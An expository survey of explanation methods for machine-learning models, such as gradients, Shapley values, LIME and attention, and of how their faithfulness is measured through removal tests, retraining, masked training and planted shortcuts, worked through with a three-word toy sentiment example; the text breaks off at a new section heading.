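# Evaluating explanation methods for machine-learning models and choosing among them automatically

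## Explanation methods and the properties asked of them

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A large neural network can have billions of these numbers, and a person cannot tell from reading them why the network rejected one loan application or labelled one film review as negative. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to answer such questions. Their main tool is the explanation method, a procedure that takes a trained model and one of its outputs and returns an account of what produced that output.

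Most methods return an attribution, which scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, a table column) for its importance to the output. Some return a rationale, a set of features given as the reasons for the output, without scores, and some return free text. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Feature scores were the most common type of explanation, and most of the methods explained single predictions rather than the whole model. For a classifier, the output being explained is usually the model's score for one class, so the same word can count towards "negative" and against "positive".

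Dozens of explanation methods exist, and they often give different explanations for the same prediction. Checking them is hard because the correct explanation is seldom known. When an explanation looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the model may have had a bad basis for its prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the input.

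### The main families of methods

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Saliency, the oldest of them, uses that rate (the gradient) directly as the feature's score. Input times gradient multiplies the rate by the feature's value, which in a linear model without a constant term gives exactly what the feature adds to the output. Both need only one backward pass through the network, so they take very little compute. When the input is text, the model turns each word into a long list of numbers and the gradient gives a score for each number. The user then has to merge these into one score per word, for instance by averaging them or taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

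Gradients go wrong where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives x no importance, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline value, a neutral value that stands for the feature's absence, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

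IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the distance to the input is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. In practice the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, and its scores depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this dependence with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 when the baseline is (1, 0).

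Removal methods need no gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, go further: they average the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which one could add the features. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are n features, then the Shapley value of feature i is

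φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Occlusion uses only the term of this sum in which every other feature is present. Computing the full sum for n features takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, which generally becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions estimate it by sampling.

The case for Shapley values rests on a theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). The theorem covers every attribution that consists of a starting value plus one score per feature present. Among these, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the starting value and scores add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more in every combination of features. However, the theorem does not define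 "absent". A user can delete a word, grey out a patch of an image or replace a table entry with one drawn at random from the data, and the Shapley values can depend on this choice.

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. LIME also caps the number of words with a non-zero coefficient to keep the result readable. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear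 even close to the input. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression returns exact Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, but not with LIME's own.

Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same at every layer. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, does something similar with differences from a reference input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports that LRP reduces to input times gradient when the network's activation functions consist of straight-line pieces, though Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no constant terms. Sundararajan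 and colleagues argue that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks with the same output on every input, because the finite steps they multiply together do not obey the chain rule of calculus. Sarpong and Commey list both methods, under their standard rules, as meeting the requirement that such networks receive the same attributions, which seems to conflict with that argument.

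Attention weights come from inside the model. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, each layer builds a new representation of every word by taking a weighted average over the words of the input. The attention weights are the weights in that average, and reading them as importance scores requires no extra computation. The usual objection, which Sarpong and Commey review, is that quite different attention weights can yield nearly the same prediction, so the output does not determine the weights. The older families of methods are still used for recent models. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still group the methods that explain a language model's output in terms of its input as perturbation, gradient and attention methods.

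### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two sharply because many papers had conflated them, and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible sentences, but nothing in its training makes those sentences reflect the model's computation.

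The opposite case also occurs in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for the classification, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked implausible because the model relied on such words, and anyone who rejected it as implausible would have missed this fault in the model.

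In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. Suppose the prediction is based on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation lists earlier convictions. The judge might question a prediction that came with no explanation, and an odd-looking explanation would invite questions. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives the judge a reason not to ask, so postcodes continue to determine the outcome of cases. The example is hypothetical, but the problem requires only that people trust explanations that look sensible.

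Asking people is therefore the wrong way to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the point to experiments that measure whether explanations help users do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested real classifiers in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* and found that high faithfulness scores did not necessarily go with high agreement with human annotators, or the reverse.

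What counts as a model's reasoning is harder to say, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition. They found instead that existing tests lean on some mix of three assumptions:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way;
- a model that decides similarly on similar inputs reasons similarly on them;
- the parts of an input contribute to the output independently of one another.

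None of these holds in general, so someone looking for a case where a given method fails can nearly always find one. An explanation is also simpler than the model, so it must leave something out. For both reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to stop asking whether a method is faithful and ask how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

### Other properties

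Faithfulness and plausibility do not exhaust what a user may want. Five more properties recur in evaluations:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stability | Similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations |
| Consistency | The same input gets the same explanation each time, and models that work alike get similar ones |
| Confidence indication | The scores let a reader tell how sure the model is of its output |
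| Compactness | The explanation is short enough for a person to take in |
| Cost | Computing time, or runs of the model, per explanation |

The fullest list is the Co-12 of Nauta and colleagues, twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co". Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether people understand the features). Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern its user. Correctness, coherence and continuity are their names for faithfulness, plausibility and stability. Their "confidence" is looser than the "confidence indication" of Atanasova and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues consider whether the explanation carries any information about certainty, whereas Atanasova and colleagues test whether one can predict the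 model's confidence from the attribution scores. Nauta and colleagues leave out running time because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation, but it still matters when choosing a method. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, but about 10 minutes to explain each prediction of a large image network.

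Some of these properties conflict. A complete account of a neural network would be its full list of parameters, which nobody could read, so explanations have to trade completeness against compactness. Evaluations have been much less thorough than the list of properties would suggest. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only hand-picked examples that looked convincing. Researchers still use the Co-12, but the meanings of its terms vary. *EXCODER* (2026), on classifying time series, measures coherence by agreement between explanation methods rather than by plausibility to people.

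### A toy model

A very small example is enough to show two methods disagreeing when neither has made a mistake. A sentiment classifier reads a review of three words: A "awful", B "dreadful" and C "slow". Its score for "negative" depends on which words remain in the review:

| Words kept | none | C | A | B | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | .10 | .15 | .85 | .85 | .85 | .90 | .90 | .90 |

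The baseline is the empty review, a usual choice for sentiment models according to *The Explanation Game* (2019). Whichever strong word is added first raises the score by .75, and the other then adds nothing. "Slow" always adds .05.

Occlusion removes one word at a time from the full review. Without "awful" the score is still .90, because "dreadful" remains, so A gets .90 − .90 = 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Without "slow" the score drops to .85, so C gets .05.

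A word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the score over the six orders in which the three words can be added. "Awful" comes before "dreadful" in three of them and adds .75 each time; in the other three it adds nothing, so its average is .375. The formula gives the same result: ⅓ × .75 for the empty set, ⅙ × 0 for {B}, ⅙ × .75 for {C} and ⅓ × 0 for {B, C}. By symmetry, B also gets .375, and C gets .05. The three values sum to .80, the full score of .90 minus the baseline score of .10, whereas the occlusion scores sum to only .05.

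"Slow" ranks first under occlusion and last under Shapley values, and both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures how much the model's output would change if one word were removed from this review, and removing "awful" changes nothing. Shapley values measure a word's average effect across all the ways of building up the review word by word, which is large for "awful". The assumption that parts of an input contribute independently fails here, since the effect of "awful" depends entirely on whether "dreadful" is present. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same pattern in a small network with two redundant inputs. Setting either input to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero, so plain gradients miss both inputs just as occlusion does.

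A linear surrogate fitted to all eight rows with equal weight gives .375, .375 and .05, the same as the Shapley values. (LIME would give more weight to the rows nearer the full review.) But it predicts about 1.09 for the full review, where the classifier's score is .90, because it has to add the full weights of both strong words while the classifier counts only one.

Choosing between two such answers requires deciding which question matters. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues compared two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at zero. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. The researchers called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

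## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

If a model relied on a feature, removing it should change the model's output. Removal tests measure that change. They need no human judges and no known right answer, and they work on any method that ranks features. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the most widely used way to evaluate explanation methods.

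### The steps of a removal test

Testing the explanation of one prediction takes four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores in the explanation, highest first.
2. Remove the top k features, or keep only those and remove the rest. Removal can mean cutting a word out, but it usually means putting in a baseline value, such as grey for a pixel or a blank marker for a word.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
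4. Summarise how far the score moved, usually over several values of k and many inputs.

A fall in the score means little by itself, since removing words at random usually lowers it too. Atanasova and colleagues therefore ran the same test on a random ranking for comparison. The steps above use only the order of the features, so two attributions with the same ranking get the same result even if their numbers differ greatly.

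### The main metrics

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. Let s(x) be the model's score for its predicted class on the full input x, and let R be the set of the k features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

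High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the selected features. Low sufficiency means that the selected features support the prediction almost as well as the whole input does. The name is misleading because a lower value means that the features are more sufficient. Both metrics depend on k, and both can be negative because a model sometimes becomes more confident without some of the words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each metric over four values of k, removing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words for comprehensiveness and keeping the same shares for sufficiency.

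Deletion and insertion curves cover every k from 0 to the number of features, d. A deletion curve starts from the full input and plots the score as features disappear in order of importance. An insertion curve starts from an input made up entirely of baseline values and plots the score as the features come back in the same order. If Rₖ is the set of the top k features, the areas under the curves are

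deletion area = (1/d) Σ from k = 1 to d of ½ [ s(x without Rₖ₋₁) + s(x without Rₖ) ]

insertion area = (1/d) Σ from k = 1 to d of ½ [ s(x with only Rₖ₋₁) + s(x with only Rₖ) ]

A faithful ranking should give a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The deletion area is s(x) minus the average comprehensiveness over the whole range of k, and the insertion area is s(x) minus the average sufficiency over the same range. In work on images, deletion is also called pixel flipping.

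Atanasova and colleagues score a method on a whole test set instead of on single predictions. They mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the words in every text, most important first, and measure the classifier's performance Pᵢ at each percentage i. The area under the threshold-performance curve is then

AUC-TP = area under the line through the points (i, P₀ − Pᵢ), for i = 0, 10, …, 100

In this form the line shows lost performance, so a larger area means performance fell sooner. If one plots Pᵢ itself, a smaller area is better.

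Two further metrics use the attribution scores themselves as well as their order. Infidelity, for which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula, treats an attribution φ as a forecast. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the forecast effect with the real one:

infidelity = average over I of [ Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

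If 1 stands for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, I is a list with a 1 for every removed word. The forecast is then the sum of the removed words' scores, and infidelity is its mean squared error. Faithfulness correlation takes the same two quantities over many subsets S of the features and computes their Pearson correlation:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [ Σ over i in S of φᵢ , s(x) − s(x without S) ]

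Doubling every score in an attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity, so only infidelity measures whether the scores are the right size.

### Scoring the toy model's explanations

The model gave the toy review a score of .90 for "negative". Occlusion gave "awful" (A) and "dreadful" (B) scores of 0 and "slow" (C) a score of .05. The Shapley values were .375 for A, .375 for B and .05 for C. With ties broken in favour of A, occlusion ranks the words C, A, B, and Shapley values rank them A, B, C.

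| | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | .05 | .05 | .75 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0 | .75 | .05 | .05 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two methods in opposite orders at each k, and both rankings reverse between k = 1 and k = 2. At k = 1 the test removes or keeps a single word. Removing "slow" lowers the score by .05 and removing "awful" doesn't change it, so occlusion has the better comprehensiveness. But "slow" alone scores only .15 and "awful" alone scores .85, so Shapley values have the better sufficiency. At k = 2 Shapley values have the better comprehensiveness, because removing both strong words leaves "slow" and lowers the score by .75, whereas removing "slow" and "awful" lowers it by only .05. Occlusion has the better sufficiency, because keeping "slow" and "awful" preserves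 the full .90, whereas keeping the two strong words gives .85.

Averaging over k = 1 and k = 2 removes the disagreement. Shapley values then score better than occlusion on both measures, with higher comprehensiveness (.375 against .05) and lower sufficiency (.05 against .375). They also score better on the full curves, with a smaller deletion area (.52 against .73) and a larger insertion area (.73 against .52). However, the average doesn't show that occlusion is right about the effect of removing single words.

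For the other two metrics, the result depends on which sets of words the tester removes. When the tester removes one word at a time, the real falls are 0, 0 and .05. These equal the occlusion scores, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and a correlation of 1, while Shapley values have an infidelity of .094 and a correlation of −1. With two words at a time, the correlation is −1 for occlusion and 1 for Shapley values. Over all seven possible sets, Shapley values do better on both metrics, with an infidelity of .08 against .16 for occlusion and a correlation of .85 against −.02.

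The three-word review illustrates a general problem. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing a metric is not a neutral decision about measurement.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Real models seldom see inputs in training like the one-word review, whose score we have so far treated as meaningful. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out, or a sentence with half its words missing, is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A model's score may fall for that reason rather than because the missing part mattered.

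Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels held most of the information needed to classify the image. The original network's accuracy had fallen mostly because the degraded photographs were unlike those it was trained on, but a removal test would have attributed the fall to the importance of the missing pixels.

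They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. Removing features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, still made a trained model's accuracy fall quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

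This second experiment is ambiguous because all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the "useless" ones to cancel that noise out of the others. Such a model does rely on them, and removing them harms it because it can no longer cancel the noise. Retraining shows which features carry information about the label, not which features the existing model uses.

Hase and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that when a single trained model's score falls after features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. A model familiar with the altered input would be a different model, so what it would have output is a separate question. They still think off-distribution inputs are a problem, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on things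 nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers that training started from.

Their example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask, a special token that marks a gap, and compares the two outputs. The mask never appeared in the training data for this task, so that data did not determine the model's output for it. Every importance score depends on this arbitrary output, so models from two training runs could learn the same thing about a word but give it different importance. This argument seems to me stronger than Hooker's because it holds even for someone who cares only about the model as it stands.

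### The choice of baseline value

An obvious remedy is to fill the gap with something less strange, such as the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image, both of which Sarpong and Commey list among the common choices. For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word:

- replacing it with the mask token;
- hiding it from the model's attention mechanism;
- cutting it out so that the text gets shorter;
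- replacing its internal representation with zeros;
- averaging the model's output over plausible substitutes that another language model proposes.

They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random and used the loss of accuracy to estimate how unusual the altered text was for the model. The mask token and the attention method reduced accuracy least. On film-review sentences, zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Plausible substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, although one might expect them to disturb the model least. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual the text is, because a substitute word can look normal and still introduce false evidence.

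The choice of baseline, the values that replace removed pixels, can also change how explanation methods rank. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied six faithfulness metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the baseline: black, white, random or uniform values. For pixel flipping, the rank correlation between the results under two different baselines (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings) sometimes fell below .2. Leaving ties aside, a τ of .2 means that 40% of all pairs of methods, or about 26 of the 66, are ordered differently under the two baselines. The exception was a metric that removes whole patches of the image instead of single pixels, for which the correlations stayed above .85. Stassin and colleagues recommend running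 every faithfulness metric with several baselines, which shows whether a ranking depends on the baseline but not which baseline gives the right ranking.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed training on the altered inputs to make them familiar to the network. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The better the explanation method, the further accuracy should fall. Comparing each method with a random ranking is essential. Three common methods, including integrated gradients, appeared to work without retraining, but all three did worse than random removal at every percentage when the network was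 retrained.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs took 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. Half of these datasets were for a reversed test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. This test was much worse at distinguishing between methods.

ROAR also evaluates a different model from the one deployed. The retrained network has the same architecture but starts from new random weights and is trained on different data. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the explanation may be wrong, or other pixels may hold the same information.

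*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this last difficulty. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an explanation may rightly pick out "great", but a model retrained without that word can still infer the sentiment from "liked". Their recursive version removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, recomputes the explanation for the new model, and then removes the next tenth. A good method should now pick out "liked". Recomputing also helps in the toy review, where occlusion gives "dreadful" a score of .75 instead of 0 once "awful" has been removed.

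On the artificial 16-feature data, where the explanation was the weights of a linear model, recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order exactly, but ordinary ROAR did not. On long medical records, which contain a lot of redundant information, only recursive ROAR showed that the gradient method was faithful.

To summarise a run in one number, Madsen, Meade and colleagues compare the performance pᵢ after removing a share rᵢ of the words with the performance bᵢ after removing the same share at random:

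RACU = area between the curves b and p, divided by the area between b and the level reached when every word is masked

A method that matches random removal scores 0, and one that destroys all the information at the first step scores 100%. A negative score means that random removal did more damage than the method.

Retraining can also let the model learn the answer from which words were removed. Suppose an explanation marks "bad" as evidence for "negative". The procedure then masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, and the retrained model can learn that "bad" means a positive review. On a synthetic reading task, performance rose slightly when 60% of the words were masked. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

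ROAR can also err in the opposite direction. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case with two features, where the label equals feature 1. Depending on the model, an attribution points to feature 1 or feature 2, with equal probability. When it points to feature 2, ROAR removes that feature, the label can still be predicted from feature 1, and the attribution scores badly. An attribution that always points to feature 1 contains no information about the model, yet its ROAR score is perfect, because removing feature 1 always removes the information needed to predict the label.

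Song and colleagues then looked for the same fault in practice. They blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring has no access to the model, so it cannot add information about it. Yet retrained accuracy fell, which means a better ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 74 of 81 with another. Scores on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, improved in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons.

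The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither removal depends on the model, but a rectangle can cover a whole wing, while a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours. In Hooker's study, the two methods that far outperformed random removal tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image, so some of the two methods' advantage could come from shape alone.

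### Training the deployed model on masked inputs

A model does not need to be retrained for each explanation method if it was originally trained to handle missing words. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. But accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing a word almost disappeared.

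Training with gaps also changed the metrics. Hase and colleagues ran a plain random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it reached an average comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models but only 31.6 for models trained with gaps. They argue that a model given inputs unlike its training data is easy to push to extreme confidence, so a search will find some set of words that does so for no good reason. The ranking of methods can also change. On pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset, Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that nearly always fixes the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, lower being better). For models trained with gaps, LIME did better (27.1 against 31.0).

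Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text in the other half. They tested this on 16 classification datasets with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Performance on complete texts did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. With every word masked, the models trained this way did about as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinarily trained models did worse than that, which shows that they did not respond sensibly to fully masked text.

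Training masks words at random, while a removal test masks the words that an explanation ranks highest, so a model that handles the first kind of masking might not handle the second. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore checked each explanation method's masks separately, with a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing means that the test found nothing unusual, but it doesn't prove that the masked inputs are like those the model was trained on.

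Faithfulness can then be measured as in recursive ROAR but without any retraining. The scores were higher than under recursive ROAR. On film-review sentences, the gradient method had a RACU of 40%, compared with 26%, and on a synthetic reading task, integrated gradients had 98%, compared with 42%. The two sets of figures come from different models, so they don't show how much of the gain is due to better measurement. Some RACU scores exceed 100%. This can happen when an attribution gives words both positive and negative scores, because the words that support the right label can be removed first, leaving those that oppose it. The remaining words push the model towards the wrong label, so it performs worse than it does with no words at all.

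Both repairs evaluate the deployed model itself, but only if its developers trained it this way, so they cannot help an auditor who has to examine a finished model. They may also change how the model works, so a developer who adopts them learns about the new model rather than the one ordinary training would have produced. The change is partly welcome, because explanation methods that also mask words, such as occlusion, no longer depend on how the model reacts to strange inputs.

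### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

F-Fidelity, a procedure by Zheng and colleagues, briefly fine-tunes a copy of a trained classifier on inputs with random parts removed, never more than a share β of the features. One copy serves for every explanation method, which avoids most of the computation ROAR requires. Because the parts are removed at random during fine-tuning, no explanation can leak the label through the pattern of missing features.

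The test then stays within the same limit. Take an explanation that selects s of the d features. Instead of removing all s, the test removes a random sample of them, of size

m = the smaller of αs and βd

where α is the share the tester would like to remove. For a review of 40 words with β = .1, the test never removes more than 4 words. If the explanation selects 20 words and α is ½, the tester would like to remove 10, and the limit brings this down to 4. The metric is the share of inputs that the copy classifies correctly when they are complete, minus the share it classifies correctly after such a removal, averaged over many random samples. A companion metric samples from the features that the explanation did not select, where the loss should be small.

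An earlier metric for graph neural networks used the same partial removal without the extra training. Zheng and colleagues point out that a fragile model can go wrong even after a small removal, and that removing a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a lot. In their experiments on images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered a known ranking of explanation methods better than earlier removal metrics did.

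The limit is a disadvantage when features are redundant. Suppose it allows only one word to be removed from the toy review, and we measure the fall in the score instead of the change of label. Shapley values select "awful" and "dreadful" at k = 2, and removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged. Occlusion selects "slow" and "awful", and removing one of them at random lowers the score by .025 on average. Occlusion therefore does better on this test, although removing both selected words lowers the score by .75 for Shapley values and only .05 for occlusion. A test that never removes both strong words cannot show that the prediction depends on the pair. F-Fidelity also scores the copy instead of the deployed classifier. The copy starts from the deployed weights, so it is presumably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, as in ROAR, but the further training may still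 change which features it relies on.

### Faithfulness only for changes the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the requirement into the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a particular model, a family of interventions (the changes one may make to the input or to the model's internal variables) and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

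- **Agreement:** the effects that its scores predict differ from the observed effects of the interventions by no more than ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Under this definition, a removal test on an ordinary classifier is invalid regardless of its scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training, not to the choice of explanation method. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained to restore masked words in texts with anywhere from none to all of the words masked. Because masks marked missing words during training, a tester can use them to remove words from the deployed model's input without retraining a copy.

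Requiring interventions to be valid still leaves open which ones to include, and in the toy review that choice changes which method is more faithful. If the family contains only single-word removals, occlusion agrees with the model exactly (ξ = 0), while Shapley values need a tolerance of .375. If it contains every possible removal, Shapley values still need .375, but occlusion needs .75 because it predicts no loss from removing both strong words. Steerling's input attribution is a form of occlusion. Steerling's training makes the effect of masking each word meaningful, but if the model treated "awful" and "dreadful" as the toy classifier does, both words would still get a score of zero.

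## Tests in which the right answer is known

In removal tests, researchers infer what a model relies on from how it responds to altered inputs. If they control the training data or the model itself, they can instead make the model rely on particular features and then check whether an explanation method finds them.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as "a photographer's watermark means a horse". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three English datasets: short film-review sentences, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted made-up tokens that never occur in the original data, and let a rule about those tokens decide the label, regardless of what the text said. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.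 There were three kinds of rule:

- one token means label 0 and another means label 1;
- the same tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present;
- both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the rules that involve two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the presence of one token alone did not reveal that a text was artificial.

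A model may ignore a planted shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues tested their models on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained with the planted texts got at least 99.7% of them right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict the label, so the models trained with the planted texts must have used the shortcut. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

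The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's k tokens that appear among the k tokens the explanation ranks highest. The table gives the results on the short film-review sentences for BERT, a transformer, and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

| | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, root of summed squares | .95 | .51 | .99 | 1.00 |
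| Gradient, average | .28 | .28 | .41 | .42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | .92 | .29 | .31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 1.00 | .71 | .71 | .71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | .85 | .98 | .77 |

Input times gradient is the best method here for the LSTM and the worst for BERT. The two gradient rows differ only in how they compute one score per word, but for BERT one finds nearly every planted token and the other misses more than half. The choice of baseline matters just as much. On long reviews with a one-token shortcut, integrated gradients for BERT had a precision of .99 with the mask token as baseline, .59 with zeros and .28 with the padding token.

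Methods that did well on an easy shortcut did not always do well on a harder one. For the LSTM on long reviews, the precision of input times gradient fell from 1.00 to .35 when the label depended on a second token. Each of these figures comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Synthetic data and transparent models

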